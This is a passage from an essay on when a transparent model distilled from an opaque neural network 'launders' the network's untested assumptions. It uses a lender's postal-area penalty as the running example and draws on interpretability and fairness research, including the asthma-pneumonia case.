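If the lender prints only the 13-point deduction for area B, applicants can't tell from the scorecard that the deduction came from the network. A critic could accuse the lender of laundering the network's assumption. That charge is more serious than inaccuracy or incomplete paperwork, so "laundering" needs a testable definition.

### Where the metaphor comes from

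Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look like honest income, often by passing them through a legitimate business. In *Machine learning is like money laundering for bias*, a talk to social scientists, the programmer Ceglowski (2016) applied the idea to software. Ceglowski argued that people can accuse programmers of rigging an algorithm, but that machine learning lets programmers disclaim responsibility because it "gives the status quo the aura of logical inevitability". In a later remark that Willison (2019) posted on a weblog, Ceglowski applied the phrase to lending, accusing companies of using machine learning to avoid limits on discrimination and then blaming the mathematics.

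Only the later version has to involve intent. Intent may affect how much blame a lender deserves, but applicants in area B lose the same 13 points whether the lender hid the network's role or never thought about it. A definition meant to protect them should therefore leave intent out.

Ceglowski used the money-laundering metaphor to criticise machine learning in general, but it fits a transparent student better than an opaque model. A launderer wants a business whose books an inspector can read, and a published scorecard is open to inspection in the same way.

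Laundering in this sense also differs from fairwashing, in which a surrogate model leaves out its teacher's unfairness. In laundering, the student model keeps the assumption it inherited from its teacher.

### Four conditions

A network has no beliefs, but anyone who relies on its predictions has to assume something about the world, such as that people in area B default more often. A transparent model launders such an assumption when all of these hold:

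1. The assumption is built into the opaque model's outputs, and nobody has defended it.
2. The student inherits it.
3. It gets less scrutiny because the student is readable.
4. The people who should scrutinise it have no record of where it came from.

An undefended assumption may still be true. If the lender approved some applicants at random and found that the network predicted their defaults correctly, it would have defended the assumption and would no longer be laundering it. An auditor can test for inheritance by comparing the student with an outcome model, as in Distill-and-Compare. The record also has to reach the right people. A lender that tells its regulator about the network but not its applicants could still be laundering the assumption as far as the applicants are concerned.

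Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help describe what the applicants are missing. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's data even if its algorithm and code are faultless. Creel makes the same point about risk scores based on past arrests. If police arrest some groups more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, and nobody can discover this by reading the algorithm or the code.

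Creel also notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The lender could publish both by releasing the scorecard and the code that fitted it. People would still lack run transparency for the training run, in which a network supplied most of the labels.

### Testing the definition

FICO has published an account of how it distilled an ensemble of trees into scorecards. The scorecards may have inherited errors from the ensemble, but FICO has not laundered them, because anyone who reads the account can ask what the ensemble got wrong. The disclosure has to be specific, though. If a lender said only that its labelling was "automated", people would have very little to ask about.

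An exact born-again tree makes the same predictions as its forest, so whether it launders an assumption depends on what its readers know. Real outcomes in the training data support many of those predictions. But no training example reached most of the leaves in Vidal and Schiffer's full trees, so those leaves hold the forest's extrapolations to kinds of people who weren't in the data. Readers who are told that the tree copies a forest can ask which leaves have data behind them, but if the publisher presents the tree as a summary of the records, readers will wrongly think the records support the extrapolations too.

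Machine-named concepts can easily meet all four conditions. A doctor who read "melanoma" in an explanation would reasonably assume the word had its usual meaning, even if the concept was as unreliable as the machine-labelled ones that Debole and colleagues tested. A record of origin helps less here than it would with a scorecard, because the doctor would know to be careful but not which concepts to doubt.

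Suppose instead that the lender pays anonymous contractors to guess which refused applicants would have repaid, and keeps no record of their names or instructions. The contractors think badly of area B, so the scorecard trained on their guesses deducts points for it. Applicants are in the same position as before, but the definition doesn't apply because it requires an opaque model. That seems arbitrary, and the definition would be better if it covered any source of labels that nobody can examine, whether human or machine.

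### Do people look less closely at a readable model?

Whether readability lowers scrutiny is a question about human behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The simplest version of the formula was

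price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives it a value of about $1.5 million, compared with about $0.8 million if it had one bathroom. They measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's inflated figure.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the formula affect how far people corrected the model? |
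|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | They corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | They corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People guessed each price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer had to predict the model's answer first | They corrected it less |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

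The differences were modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.35 in the second and fourth, judging by the reported test statistics. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model, although those who saw the formula made worse price estimates.

The formula seems to have distracted people more than it reassured them. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-input formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw an eight-input black box. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula kept people from noticing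 the odd layout, which would explain why the warning removed the gap.

The experiments only partly support the idea that a readable student protects its assumptions from scrutiny, because they tested whether members of the public notice a bad prediction, not whether an auditor questions a coefficient or asks where it came from. Someone looking for faults in a formula may do much better. The researchers themselves chose the unusual apartments after seeing from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. A more direct test would show auditors the same penalty for area B, either in a scorecard or in a network's predictions, and count how many asked for evidence.

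Rules can also subject the assumption to less scrutiny than it would get in a network that was still making decisions, regardless of what readers do. An American refusal notice can be correct without mentioning the network, and a bank's inventory of models may omit a network that it has retired.

### Why not judge the scorecard on its own?

One objection is that a rule's origin is irrelevant. Everyone can see the deduction for area B and decide if it is acceptable, whether it came from a clerk, a network or a random draw.

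Sometimes a lender can judge the deduction for postal area without knowing anything about the network. If the law forbids lenders to use postal area, the deduction is unacceptable. If the lender has real outcomes for everyone it scores, it can check the deduction against them.

But reading a rule is often not enough to judge it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules people can't understand, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can understand but can't see why they should hold. One study it discusses found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. That rule is clear, but nobody can tell from the rule alone whether it reflects something real about those employees.

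Selbst and Barocas argue that once people understand a rule, they usually judge it by intuition. This can lead them to reject a real pattern because it seems strange, or to accept a false one because they can think of a convincing explanation. Anyone could invent a reason why residents of area B default more often, and it would sound just as convincing if the pattern existed only in the network's outputs.

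Selbst and Barocas would therefore ask developers to document the decisions behind a model, including how they chose the outcome to predict, collected and labelled the data, and selected the inputs. Such records can also help the developer. They imagine a lender that uses social media data and is sued by black applicants it refused credit. The lender's engineer can't explain why the data predict default, but the records may show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the racial disparity. A court that looked only at the model's rule would not learn this. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with good records.

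Another answer to the objection comes from the philosophy of science. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", rather than a model's opacity, is usually what limits our understanding of the world. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, is about as transparent as a model can be. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. But at first the model showed only how segregation could arise, because nobody had tested whether such preferences drive people's moves in real cities.

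Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future diseases, from patients' records | Weaker, because the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Very weak, because the network also responds to grooming and to how people pose |

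The last network was accurate by ordinary standards. Given five photographs of each man, it scored 91 percent at telling a gay man from a straight one. The researchers who built it took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network used grooming and similar cues, so its accuracy does not support that theory.

Sullivan is writing about scientific understanding, but the idea also applies to fairness in lending. Repayment records link the lender's scorecard to actual outcomes for accepted borrowers but not for refused applicants, and only a record of where the labels came from will show that this link is missing. If the lender later obtains outcomes for a random sample of refused applicants, it can use them to judge the scorecard, and the origin of the old labels will matter much less.

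The objection is weakest when a machine has computed the inputs, because then even the meaning of a rule depends on where those inputs came from.

### Aren't human labels just as opaque?

It may seem unfair to single out networks, because people can't fully explain their own judgements either, and many data sets contain labels from annotators nobody can trace.

One difference is that people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose 50 clerks each label an equal share of the applicants, and their individual errors about area B vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two clerks' errors, the typical error in the scorecard's penalty is

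6 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/50) points.

With independent clerks, *ρ* is zero and the typical error is 0.85 points. A network whose error comes from the same distribution is like a single clerk who labels everyone, so its typical error stays at 6 points. But clerks who live in the same city and had the same training may well share a prejudice. If *ρ* is 0.25, their typical error is 3.1 points, and hiring more clerks cannot bring it below 3. The advantage of human labels therefore depends on how varied the annotators are. Several networks might help in the same way, although the eight language models that graded the literacy study all erred in the same direction.

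Another difference is that an auditor can ask a clerk what they took the instructions to mean, and a manager can correct the clerk. But a network is easier to test repeatedly. If the lender has kept it, an auditor can change only an applicant's postal area and get a new prediction, thousands of times if necessary, whereas a clerk who has already judged the applicant will remember the first answer.

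Whichever source the lender uses, its staff should be able to say why they chose it and how they checked it. Selbst and Barocas point out that in a lawsuit, a model's developers may have to answer these questions under oath. The anonymous contractors are as bad as a discarded network because the lender can neither question them nor repeat their work.

### Doesn't distillation bring assumptions into the open?

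A defender of distillation could argue that it exposes the assumption rather than laundering it, because the penalty for area B was hidden in the network and is now printed on a scorecard.

The best evidence for this view is the pneumonia case, in which a model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But researchers found the asthma pattern in a less accurate system that they could read. The pattern arose because patients with asthma usually received intensive care.

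The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

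In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and an additive model, which fits a curve for each input and adds terms for a few pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (AUC 0.858 against 0.846). It reproduced the asthma pattern and showed two similar ones that the earlier study had not recognised, with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

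The heart rate curve had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that 91 percent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered zero for every normal rate.

This model learned from recorded deaths, not from a network's predictions, so it shows the value of readability rather than of distillation. But an additive student of the 1990s network could well have shown the asthma pattern too, and Distill-and-Compare uses students in this way. Distillation can therefore expose an assumption or launder it, depending on whether anyone examines the student to learn about the teacher.

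Exposing an assumption also takes knowledge from outside the model, even when its curves are readable. Asthma had its own term in the model, and doctors knew independently that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The jumps in the risk curve for age, at 67 and 86, were harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the one at 86. They add that the jump at 86 could also be an artefact, and propose training on another sample to find out.

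An inherited assumption is even harder to notice when it operates through another variable, as when the points for house value include the penalty for area B. It is also hard to notice when it looks reasonable. Doctors investigated the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but a regulator who already expects more defaults in area B has no such reason to question the 13 points.
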